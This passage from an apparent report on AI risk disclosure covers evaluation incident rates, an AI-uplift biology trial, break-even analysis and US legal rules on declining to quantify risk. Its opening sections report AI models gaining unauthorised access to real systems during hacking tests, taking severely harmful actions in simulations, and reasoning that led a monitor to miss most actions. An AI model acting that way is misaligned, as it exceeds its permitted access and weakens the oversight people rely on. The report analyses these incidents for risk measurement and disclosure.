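The rate in the last row is about 2,500 times lower than the rate in the first, although it includes one more incident. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This was a sensible way to look for missed incidents, and it found no others of similar or worse severity. But the search covered many evaluations and training runs that had nothing to do with hacking. If a company used it to advertise a rate of less than one in 100 million, most of the transcripts in the denominator would be ones in which an attack was never likely.

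Readers also need to know what the original denominator contains. A week before the fourth incident became public, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic that it had not fully answered this question. He wanted to know which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

The rate of 2.1 per 100,000 comes from evaluations that instructed models to attack something and ran them without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, so it doesn't apply to ordinary use. Probably few of the 141,006 runs involved both an open connection and an intended target that the model couldn't reach, so the rate also doesn't measure the chance of an attack under those conditions. When Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful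 action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Those rates may be too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the situation was fake. The chance in a real case could be far from both 2 in 100,000 and 82%.

The search could also have missed incidents within the set. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This test was separate from the July search, but any reviewer that reads a model's reasoning might make the same mistake. If the July search found only half of the incidents, the true rate would be about twice as high.

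A count also gives unequal incidents the same weight. In one of the July cases, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model in the January case tried eight times to abandon the exercise before it broke into a third party's machine.

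A fair summary might read: "We searched 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. We found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, about 2 per 100,000 runs (95% interval 0.4 to 6). These models ran without our usual safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. We later found a fourth incident that the search had missed."

### Intervals from trials

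A randomised trial can show how much a model adds to what people could do without it, which counts can't show because they have no comparison group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

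Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main endpoint, compared with five of 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If about seven in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, this interval is consistent with about two to 17 in 100 succeeding with AI.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to show that AI didn't help, but many readers would draw that conclusion if a developer truthfully reported "no significant uplift". Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise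 in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results suggest some benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the probability of any benefit at about 85%. It is a coincidence that this interval and the earlier one both end at 2.62, since the earlier one was calculated separately for the whole sequence of tasks.

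The estimate of 1.4 should also be treated with caution, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. A good summary would give both results: "Few people in either group completed the sequence, and the trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold increase. A later analysis of all tasks suggested a modest benefit."

A developer that wants to claim no meaningful uplift should decide before the trial how much uplift would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies below that level. If a doubling would matter, this trial doesn't support the claim, because the interval extends to 2.62. It would support a claim that uplift on the main endpoint was less than threefold, at least for the people and models tested.

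Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. More skilled users, specialised tools or newer models might produce a larger effect. The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of people, not these possibilities. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the success rates provide little evidence about whether a novice could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project.

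### Break-even analysis

A developer that can't give even a rough probability may still have to decide whether to pay for a safeguard. It can use break-even analysis, which US federal guidance recommends for benefits that agencies can't quantify. The earlier calculation for a €1 million safeguard against the power cut was a simple example.

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss. If the annual probability of the loss is *p*, the safeguard saves an average of 0.5 × *p* × $100 billion a year, so it breaks even when *p* is 0.4%. More generally, the break-even probability is the annual cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk the safeguard removes.

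People who disagree about the probability of a harm may still agree about the decision, if a safeguard is worth buying at either 1% or 10%. If the plausible range is instead 0.1% to 2%, more research could change the developer's choice, because the safeguard may not be worth buying at 0.1%. Research that only moved the estimate from 1% to 2% would not change it.

The answer depends heavily on the other assumptions, as the table shows.

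| Assumption | Break-even annual probability |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4% |
| The safeguard removes 10% of the risk, not half | 2% |
| The loss would be $10 billion | 4% |
| The $200 million is a single payment for five years of protection, ignoring interest | 0.08% |
| Society treats the loss as three times as bad as its dollar value | 0.13% |

A company that doesn't want to buy the safeguard could raise the threshold fivefold by assuming that the safeguard works badly. A disclosure should therefore give the evidence for the safeguard's effect and show the result under less favourable assumptions. Otherwise the method only replaces a guess about the probability with a guess about the safeguard's effectiveness.

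The last row of the table reflects a more basic limit of the calculation, which uses expected losses. Paté-Cornell points out that this isn't enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. A 0.2% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, but a government might reasonably pay more than that to avoid it, because recovering from a $100 billion loss is much harder than paying a known bill. For harms that people can't recover from at all, a monetary break-even figure is of little use.

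Readers may also mistake 0.4% for an estimate of the risk, when it is only the threshold at which the decision changes. The developer still has to say which side of the threshold it thinks the risk is on, and why. Even a risk below the threshold may be unacceptable. At 0.3% a year, this safeguard costs more than it saves, but the expected loss is still $300 million a year, so the developer may need to find a cheaper safeguard or reconsider the release.

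### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes giving two numbers where a single probability would hide how little anyone knows. "Belief" measures the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between the two numbers represents ignorance.

He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank.

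- Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one of the six faces is known to have one.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces could all have stars too.
- A simple probability estimate is 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*. Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance, so an expert who assigns little to ignorance and one who assigns a lot can both arrive at a probability of 0.25.

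| *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the rest is chance, while the second knows almost nothing. As with the two developers who both reported 2%, a policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell whether more research would help. Lohn also shows that two groups could give probabilities of 0.1% and 25% while having the same belief of 0.05%. The groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know.

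Quoting only one of these numbers can mislead readers. A developer that had never tested a model for a dangerous ability would have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If it published only the belief, readers might think it had found the model safe. A campaigner could also present the plausibility of 1 as proof of danger. A disclosure should give both numbers and say which tests would narrow the gap.

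Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If neither knows how to divide the remaining probability between catastrophe and safety, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the remainder to safe outcomes, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a belief and plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts their disagreement as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The combined belief can be lower than either expert's figure because both rules treat each expert as independent evidence, mostly against catastrophe. For experts who aren't independent, such as those who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests a different method that gives a result closer to an average.

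Lohn acknowledges an important shortcoming: there are many combination rules, and some can give paradoxical results. He also accepts that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable, and that they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. When experts conflict, belief and plausibility may not be valid limits on the probability. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the harm and how strong it is against it. A developer can answer those two questions in words, without choosing a combination rule.

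The theory is much older than its use for AI. Aven and Zio (2011) list it, under the name evidence theory, among five ways of representing uncertainty in risk assessment. Bayesians object that ordinary probability is sufficient. Paté-Cornell argues that Bayesian probabilities, which express a degree of confidence based on all the available information, cover both randomness and ignorance.

A Bayesian might give each of the die's three hidden faces a 50% chance of having a star. The die then has one, two, three or four stars with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the overall chance of rolling a star is 5/12, or 42%. Publishing the whole distribution, as at level 5 of the 1996 scale, would show the uncertainty about the number of stars without new vocabulary. But the 50% is an assumption, and another Bayesian who expected the hidden faces to resemble the visible ones would get 33%.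 More evidence would bring the two estimates closer. With only three faces visible, a reader who rejects both assumptions can still rely on the chance being between 1/6 and 4/6.

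## Grounds for not quantifying in environmental and regulatory impact statements

If a developer publishes neither a full estimate nor a bound, readers will want to know why. US federal agencies have been answering that question since 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) began requiring them to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Presidents have also ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of important regulations. Opponents of a decision often sue, so judges have had to decide which reasons for omitting a number are acceptable.

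### Unmeasured values and missing facts

NEPA, as reproduced by the Department of the Interior, requires agencies to find ways to give "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" appropriate consideration alongside economic and technical matters. If a dam would produce $40 million of electricity a year but flood a valley that people love, the agency can't leave the valley out of its decision just because nobody has put a price on it.

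In that example the agency knows what will happen to the valley, but often an agency doesn't know what will happen. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees the act, wrote a rule for such cases (reprinted in Federal Register, 1986). An agency had to obtain missing information if it was essential to a choice among alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant. If the agency couldn't obtain the information and went ahead anyway, it had to describe the worst case and give "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence".

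In guidance from 1981, the council gave the example of a plant whose cooling system would suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery, along with milder, more probable outcomes.

The council came to regard the rule as a mistake. One problem was that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'". Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, told the council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council also complained that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful.

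Not everyone accepted this account. Of the 184 comments on the proposed replacement, 81 came from business and industry. One critic suggested that agencies were resisting the rule because they didn't want to admit the harm their favoured projects could do. The council replied that it had called worst-case analysis flawed, never impossible, and that the new rule would give reluctant agencies no escape.

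### The four duties in the 1986 rule

The replacement, 40 CFR 1502.22, kept the duty to obtain essential information at any cost short of exorbitant. It recognised two reasons for not having the information: the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get it. In either case the impact statement had to include:

- a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable
- an explanation of why it mattered for evaluating the harm
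- a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence
- the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using approaches or methods that scientists generally accept.

The rule applied to "reasonably foreseeable" harms, which included low-probability catastrophes. The analysis of a catastrophe needed credible scientific evidence, could not rest on pure conjecture, and had to stay within the "rule of reason". Judges had developed that last test so that agencies would not have to discuss remote and highly speculative consequences, but they also held that an agency could not avoid writing a statement just because it would involve forecasting.

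One commenter asked the council to require agencies to state the probability of each harm. The council refused, but it left agencies free to give a probability and encouraged them to do so when the figure was "relatively reliable" and would help readers put the analysis in perspective. It also declined to prescribe a method such as risk assessment, because the gaps in agencies' knowledge varied widely and a prescribed method might soon be out of date.

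A developer could apply the four duties to the invented power cut like this:

"We do not know how many criminal groups would try to use the model against an electricity distributor, and we know of no way to find out. The expected damage rises in proportion to the number of attempts. Hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Our model solves 70% of a set of hacking exercises. One outside reviewer thinks criminals will prefer ransomware, while another expects imitators after a first success. We think that an attack could succeed and that the power would then probably be off for one to three days, but that few groups have the other skills needed."

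This passage gives no probability of harm, but readers can see which missing fact matters most and challenge the claim about the other skills. It includes both reviewers' opinions because the council required agencies to report responsible opposing views.

The cost standard was stricter than it may look. The council said that "overall costs" included delay and staff time as well as money. But it intended agencies to judge the cost of information in light of the needs of the whole programme, rather than weigh it against the severity of the harm. If a laboratory trial would cost $3 million and the model cost $500 million to train, the developer might believe that the trial isn't worth the money, but it could hardly call the cost exorbitant.

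### What remains of the rule

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had ordered the Forest Service to write a worst-case analysis of how a proposed ski resort in Washington State would affect a herd of mule deer. The Court held that neither NEPA nor earlier case law required a worst-case analysis, and it accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's reasons for dropping the requirement. It also noted that the amended rule "retains the duty to describe the consequences of a remote, but potentially severe impact". Agencies therefore did not have to speculate about the most extreme outcome, but they still had to discuss an improbable disaster if they had evidence for it.

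The rule, renumbered 1502.21, remained in force until 2025. In January of that year President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the council had written its regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all the regulations from 11 April, and a final rule confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. The council said that without the 1977 order it lacked the power to bind other agencies. It didn't argue that the four duties were a bad way to handle missing information, so a drafter can still use them as a model.

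Agencies now follow their own procedures. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) lists more than twenty new rules, manuals and notices. For instance, the Navy rescinded its procedures, while the Defense Department issued department-wide ones. The law firm Venable (2026) says many of the new procedures are non-binding guidance, which a later administration can change more easily than a regulation. No single rule now requires every agency to disclose what it doesn't know, so anyone who wants to hold an agency to that duty has to start with that agency's own documents.

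The act still requires agencies to use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of their statements. Congress amended it in 2023 to limit how much research agencies must do when deciding what level of review a project needs. They must do new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are "not unreasonable". A cost can be unreasonable long before it is exorbitant, so agencies can justify forgoing research more easily under this standard than under the 1986 rule.

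The Supreme Court also made lawsuits harder to win. *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a new railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The justices ruled 8–0 that the board approving the railway didn't have to consider the effects of drilling or refining the oil. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* quotes the court calling the act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Judges must now give substantial deference to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study.

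This allows an agency to leave out a harm because it comes from a separate project, whether or not anyone could measure it. An AI developer might similarly argue that the criminals would be responsible for a power cut. But a risk disclosure is largely meant to describe what other people might do with a model. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, covers expert-level help with a weapon that somebody else would use.

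### Attacks whose probability nobody knows

The closest precedents for AI misuse are lawsuits about terrorism, because both depend on the choices of people the assessor can't observe. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2006), a Californian group challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval of a storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon power plant. The commission had given four reasons for refusing to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four.

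The commission argued that an attack was too remote from the ordinary consequences of granting a licence. The judges found this hard to reconcile with the "top to bottom" security review the commission began after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The commission also argued that any analysis would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk. The judges replied that the commission could study likely methods of attack, the plant's weak points and the possible releases of radiation without "the numeric probability of a specific attack". They pointed out that it had already accepted this approach in a 1983 draft policy on severe accidents, which endorsed expert judgement where data were scarce, expressed as either subjective probabilities or qualitative assessments.

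The commission next argued that the group was demanding a worst-case analysis. The judges agreed that the law no longer required one, but the group had asked for the range of effects an attack would likely have, not the most extreme ones.

Finally, the commission said that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security information. The judges agreed that secrecy could change who saw the analysis, but they did not accept it as a reason to skip the analysis. The public could also contribute information even if it couldn't read the result.

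Under the decision, the commission could omit a precise figure for the likelihood of an attack, but it still had to judge that likelihood. It had to examine the consequences only if the risk was "not insignificant", and deciding that requires at least a rough idea of how probable an attack is.

In its brief to the Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, the Justice Department framed one issue as whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider an attack even if the risk was "not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Court declined to take the case, so it did not decide the question.

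The commission then wrote a supplementary assessment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the group's challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). The court also held that the commission didn't have to share the sensitive material in a closed hearing. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Navy won a similar case in the same court about a site in downtown San Diego because it had considered the relevant factors in a possible attack. The Ninth Circuit therefore required some analysis, but once an agency had done some, its opponents found it much harder to win.

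The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, took a different view in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). The state wanted the commission to study an aircraft attack before it renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence for twenty years. The court ruled against the state for two independent reasons: it found no reasonably close causal link between renewing the licence and the effects of an attack, and it found that the commission had already done enough. The commission had stated that the threat of sabotage "cannot be accurately quantified", but it had also concluded that the damage would be no worse than from a severe accident with an internal cause, which it had analysed. The state offered no evidence against this comparison and didn't show how a more specific study would be more useful.

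Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes the two rulings as a split between the courts. The rulings conflict on whether a licence can count as a cause of an attack. They are closer on how to treat an unknown probability, because neither court held that it alone justified saying nothing. The New Jersey judges relied on a causal argument and on a limit to the consequences.

An AI developer could use the same kind of comparison. It might say that it can't estimate how often criminals would use its model to attack an electricity distributor, but that each attack would do no more damage than the longest power cut the distributor has already planned for. Readers would then need to see the existing analysis of that power cut and a reason to believe an attack would be no worse. The comparison would fail if an attacker could cut the power and also disable the equipment engineers use to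 restore it.

The Ninth Circuit and Third Circuit cases are also relevant to whether a company's disclosure is consistent with its conduct. An AI company that keeps expensive safeguards against biological weapons has presumably formed some view of who might try to build such weapons and how the model could help them. If the company says in its disclosure that nobody can assess the threat, a reviewer should ask how it chose the safeguards.

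### A wide range does not justify zero

Agencies sometimes leave an effect unquantified because published estimates of it vary widely. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the Ninth Circuit reviewed fuel-economy standards for light trucks in which the agency had, for this reason, put no monetary value on reducing carbon dioxide emissions. The court found this arbitrary because the value was "certainly not zero" and the agency had put figures on other uncertain benefits, such as less noise and congestion.

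An effect that is given no value in a cost-benefit calculation counts as zero. Suppose a standard costs $1.2 billion, saves $1 billion of fuel and prevents 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. If the emissions are given no value, the calculation shows a net loss of $200 million. In 2010 the federal government adopted four values for a tonne of carbon dioxide, from about $5 to $65. The standard would have a net loss of $100 million at $5 and a net gain of $1.1 billion at $65. Leaving the emissions out therefore gives a worse result than using even the lowest of the four values. An agency that can't choose among the values can show the result for each.

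The same thing can happen in a safety disclosure when a developer adds up the expected losses from five scenarios and leaves out a sixth because experts disagree about it. The total is then the same as if the sixth scenario were harmless.

*Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017) dealt with pipelines that would carry gas to power stations in Florida. The commission had not estimated the emissions from burning the gas, partly because it couldn't know exactly how much the stations would use. The appeals court in Washington, DC held that the commission should have given a quantitative estimate or explained more specifically why it could not. The judges accepted that the estimate would depend on assumptions, but said some educated assumptions are inevitable in an environmental review.

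The commission could have made a first estimate with simple arithmetic. Burning a thousand cubic feet of gas releases about 55 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a project carrying a billion cubic feet a day could lead to emissions of about 20 million tonnes a year at full capacity. The net increase would be lower if the pipelines ran partly empty or the gas replaced coal. The commission could have published the 20 million tonnes as an upper bound and explained in words why the net increase might be lower.

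*Seven County* has weakened this precedent, since an agency may now be able to treat the power stations as separate projects and leave them out of its review. It didn't reject the requirement that, for effects within the review, an agency either give a number or give a specific reason for not doing so. But judges will probably accept a thinner explanation than they would have in 2017.

### Costs and benefits of regulations

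Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, also requires an economic analysis for most important federal regulations. Agencies must include both the effects they can usefully measure and those that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". They may adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. President Obama's Executive Order 13563 of 2011 gave human dignity and fairness as examples of values that may be impossible to quantify.

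The Office of Management and Budget explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to reinstate it. Under the 2003 version, agencies should preferably give a monetary value where feasible. Otherwise they should give a physical quantity, such as the number of injuries prevented, or a description if they can't quantify the effect.

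An agency that describes an effect qualitatively should also give any relevant numbers it has, explain the main reasons why it can't quantify the effect, and discuss the strengths and limits of its qualitative information. If an unquantified effect influences the decision, the agency should explain its reasoning, which may include the effect's nature, timing, likelihood, location and distribution. It should also list all the unquantified effects in a summary table and mark the most important, considering how certain, large and reversible they are.

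Circular A-4 contrasts two reasons a number may be missing. An agency may know how dangerous something is but not how many people are exposed to it, or its estimate of the danger may itself rest on highly speculative assumptions. An AI developer could write "we cannot quantify this risk" in either case. For fraud with cloned voices, it may know roughly how much a victim loses but not how many victims there are. For sabotage by a model, it may not know whether the model would ever attempt it. Readers would learn much more if the developer gave the specific reason.

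When scientific studies conflict sharply, the 2003 text allows an agency to present separate scenarios without stating their probabilities, along with any information that might help readers judge which is most likely. For regulations with effects above $1 billion a year, however, it calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. Safety frameworks could similarly require more quantification as the stakes rise, accepting a short description for a minor harm and requiring at least a range for a catastrophic one, although catastrophic harms usually have the least data.

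### When judges rejected "we cannot quantify this"

Executive Order 12866 does not give anyone a right to sue. But some agencies' own statutes require them to consider economic effects, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has lost two major cases for failing to quantify those effects.

In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have required companies to include shareholders' board nominees in the voting materials they send out. The commission recognised that boards might spend money opposing those nominees but didn't estimate how much, although commenters had supplied figures from past contests. The court found, among other faults, that the commission had failed to quantify certain costs or explain why it couldn't.

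In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit reviewed a rule requiring companies to disclose more about buying back their own shares. The SEC said it lacked the data to quantify many of the rule's effects. Commenters had suggested ways to do so, and the court held that the SEC had to take those suggestions seriously. The court gave the SEC 30 days to correct the problem. The SEC missed the deadline, and the court struck down the rule that December.

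In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013), another financial regulator successfully defended a rule whose benefit it had described only qualitatively. Fund managers complained that the agency had not quantified how much the data-collection rule would help prevent financial crises. The court in Washington answered that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". A financial crisis resembles an AI catastrophe in being rare, damaging and dependent on many people's decisions. The cost of opposing a nominee is much easier to estimate, because companies have paid it before.

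The SEC was hurt in both of its cases because someone outside the agency had offered data or a method. A claim that an effect can't be quantified is hard to defend once a commenter has shown how to quantify it. A reviewer of an AI disclosure could apply the same test by looking for a published method, such as SaferAI's for cyberattacks, and asking why the developer didn't use it.

### Whether agencies should guess

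Legal scholars disagree about how often agencies should be allowed to describe effects without quantifying them. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulations in the Obama administration, argues in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that agencies sometimes know too little to give even a useful range. He recommends break-even analysis in that situation and thinks it works best when the agency can find an upper or lower bound or a comparable case.

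Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner think agencies give up on quantification too easily. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), they favour making an estimate from whatever evidence exists and improving it as more arrives. An official who approves a regulation already has some estimate in mind, as does a developer who calls a risk "low". And if agencies can declare a benefit unquantifiable, they have less reason to collect the data needed to quantify it.

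The disagreement matters most when the plausible range includes values both above and below the break-even figure, which was about 3.5% for the €1 million safeguard against the power cut. If the developer has good grounds for thinking the chance of an attack is below that figure, Sunstein's approach is enough.

If the range runs from 1% to 10%, the developer has to decide which part of it to believe. This makes Masur and Posner's argument stronger, because readers can't check that decision unless the developer discloses its estimate. A published guess of 1% could also help another company decide on a safeguard with a different price, which a statement that the risk was low enough could not do.

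### The accepted reasons and their conditions

The table lists reasons American law has accepted for not quantifying, and what an agency still had to provide. Some of these reasons come from rules no longer in force or from courts whose decisions bind only part of the country.

| Reason for giving no number | What the agency still had to provide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to get the information | The gap, why it matters, the existing evidence and the agency's own evaluation | 1986 rule |
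| The information costs too much | The same four things, and the cost had to be exorbitant | 1986 rule |
| Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack | An account of how an attack could happen and what it would do, unless the risk is insignificant | *San Luis Obispo* (2006) |
| The harm would be no worse than one already studied | The existing study, with no contrary evidence left unanswered | *New Jersey* (2009) |
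| The effect has no accepted measure | A description, the reason it has no number, and its place in a ranked table | Circular A-4 |
| The information is secret | The analysis itself, with limits on who may read it | *San Luis Obispo* (2006) |
| The harm is pure conjecture | No analysis of the harm, if no credible scientific evidence supports it | 1986 rule |

The last reason is the easiest for AI developers to abuse, because critics and companies often disagree about whether a scenario such as loss of control is conjecture. The council's standard was evidence from generally accepted scientific methods, and that evidence need not include a past disaster. An experiment in which a model evades its operators' control would be evidence about one step of the scenario. It would make a one-line dismissal hard to justify, though it wouldn't show that the whole scenario is probable.

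### Why developers face less pressure than agencies

Federal agencies have to follow these rules because someone can take them to court. Before adopting a regulation, an agency usually publishes a draft, receives comments and answers the important ones. Judges can read that record and strike down the regulation. Few of these conditions hold for an AI company that decides on its own to release a model. It doesn't have to publish a draft of its risk assessment or reply to critics. An outsider who thinks the company could have estimated a risk usually has no way to make it try, and may be unable to produce a better estimate without the company's test data.

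Judges defer to agencies partly because agencies have expertise, and agency officials also answer to an elected government. AI developers have expertise too, but they earn money from the models they assess. Agencies can also be biased towards their own projects, as the critic of the 1986 rule suspected, but a company's financial interest is more direct. A reviewer therefore has good reason to demand a fuller explanation from a developer than a judge would now demand from an agency.

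NEPA is also purely procedural. An agency that has considered the evidence can disclose that a project might cause a disaster and still approve it. Many AI safety frameworks go further and commit the company to adding safeguards or delaying a release when a model crosses a threshold. If a disclosure supports such a decision, the four duties of 1986 aren't sufficient. A developer could list everything it doesn't know about the power cut and still leave readers unable to tell whether the model had crossed the company's threshold. The developer would also have to say how much missing information it will accept before it holds the model back.

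## Grounds for not quantifying in company accounts, climate reports and prospectuses

Outsiders can rarely sue an AI developer for failing to estimate a harm to the public, but investors can sue a company that misleads them about its own losses. Accounting bodies and securities regulators have therefore worked out in some detail when a company may warn of a possible loss without quantifying it. Most of these rules concern losses to the company, so they leave out much of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. They are still useful for drafting AI risk disclosures, because several require a company to explain why it gives no estimate.

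### A lawsuit under American accounting rules

American companies use the accounting standard ASC 450-20 for loss contingencies. A loss contingency is an existing situation that may have cost the company money, with the answer depending on some future event. The usual example is a lawsuit that a court has not yet decided. Management sorts the loss into one of three classes:

- probable, if the future event is likely to occur
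- reasonably possible, if the chance is more than remote but less than likely
- remote, if the chance is slight.

The standard doesn't define these words with percentages. Many accountants take "likely" to mean a chance of about 70% to 80%, but two companies with the same lawsuit and legal advice can still classify it differently.

Suppose criminals have used a model to cause the invented power cut, and the electricity distributor sues the developer for $60 million. The developer's lawyers think it will pay between $10 million and $40 million if it loses. The table shows what the developer would do.

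| Lawyers' view of losing | Charge against profit now | What the developer tells investors |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | None | Usually nothing |
| Reasonably possible | None | The nature of the case, and either "up to $40 million" or a statement that it can't make an estimate |
| Probable, with $15 million the best estimate | $15 million | The nature of the case, and a possible further loss of up to $25 million |
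| Probable, with no figure in the range better than another | $10 million, the bottom of the range | The nature of the case, and a possible further loss of up to $30 million |
| Probable, but nobody can reasonably estimate the amount | None | The nature of the case, and a statement that it can't make an estimate |

The charge isn't an expected loss. A lawsuit with a 40% chance of costing $40 million has an expected cost of $16 million, but the developer would charge nothing against profit. A lawsuit with a 90% chance of costing $10 million has an expected cost of $9 million, and the developer would charge the full $10 million. An investor who reads only the profit figure could conclude the second lawsuit is more serious.

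The standard also covers only situations that already exist on the date of the accounts. A company can't record a loss for general business risks, so it can't record one for a power cut that criminals might cause next year, however probable. Even after an attack, the developer doesn't have to disclose a claim that the distributor hasn't yet made unless the claim is probable and an unfavourable result is at least reasonably possible. Company accounts are therefore a poor source of early warnings about AI.

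### What happened when banks kept saying that they couldn't estimate

The statement that no estimate is possible was meant for hard cases, but large American banks came to use it routinely when they faced many mortgage lawsuits after the financial crisis. A bank could write quarter after quarter that it was unable to estimate its losses, then announce a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars without having warned investors of the size.

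From 2010, SEC staff challenged this in letters to the banks. They asked what each bank did every quarter to try to develop an estimate. For each important case, they also asked what specifically prevented one and when the bank expected that to change. The staff did not insist on a precise figure, and they let banks combine the estimates for their cases so that an opponent in one lawsuit could not see what the bank expected to pay.

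Several banks then gave a range. In its accounts for 2010, JPMorgan Chase estimated reasonably possible losses of zero to about $4.5 billion, on top of what it had already set aside. Bank of America gave a range of $145 million to $1.5 billion. The banks still left out cases they considered impossible to estimate.

The banks could eventually pay more than the top of their ranges. In the third quarter of 2013 alone, JPMorgan recorded more than $9 billion of legal expenses. Some of that came from cases that had begun or grown since 2010, and a range for the cases known at one date can't include those later costs. Similarly, a developer's range for the harms it has identified doesn't cover any it has missed.

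The SEC staff's last question would be especially useful for AI. A developer that can't estimate how many groups would attempt an attack might expect to know more after a year of monitoring misuse, or it might not expect ever to find out. In the first case, readers can ask for the number a year later.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, proposed in 2008 to change its standard so that companies would give more figures about lawsuits. Companies and their lawyers objected that opponents in court would use the figures against them, and the board dropped the project in 2012.

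### IAS 37 and disclosures that would damage the company

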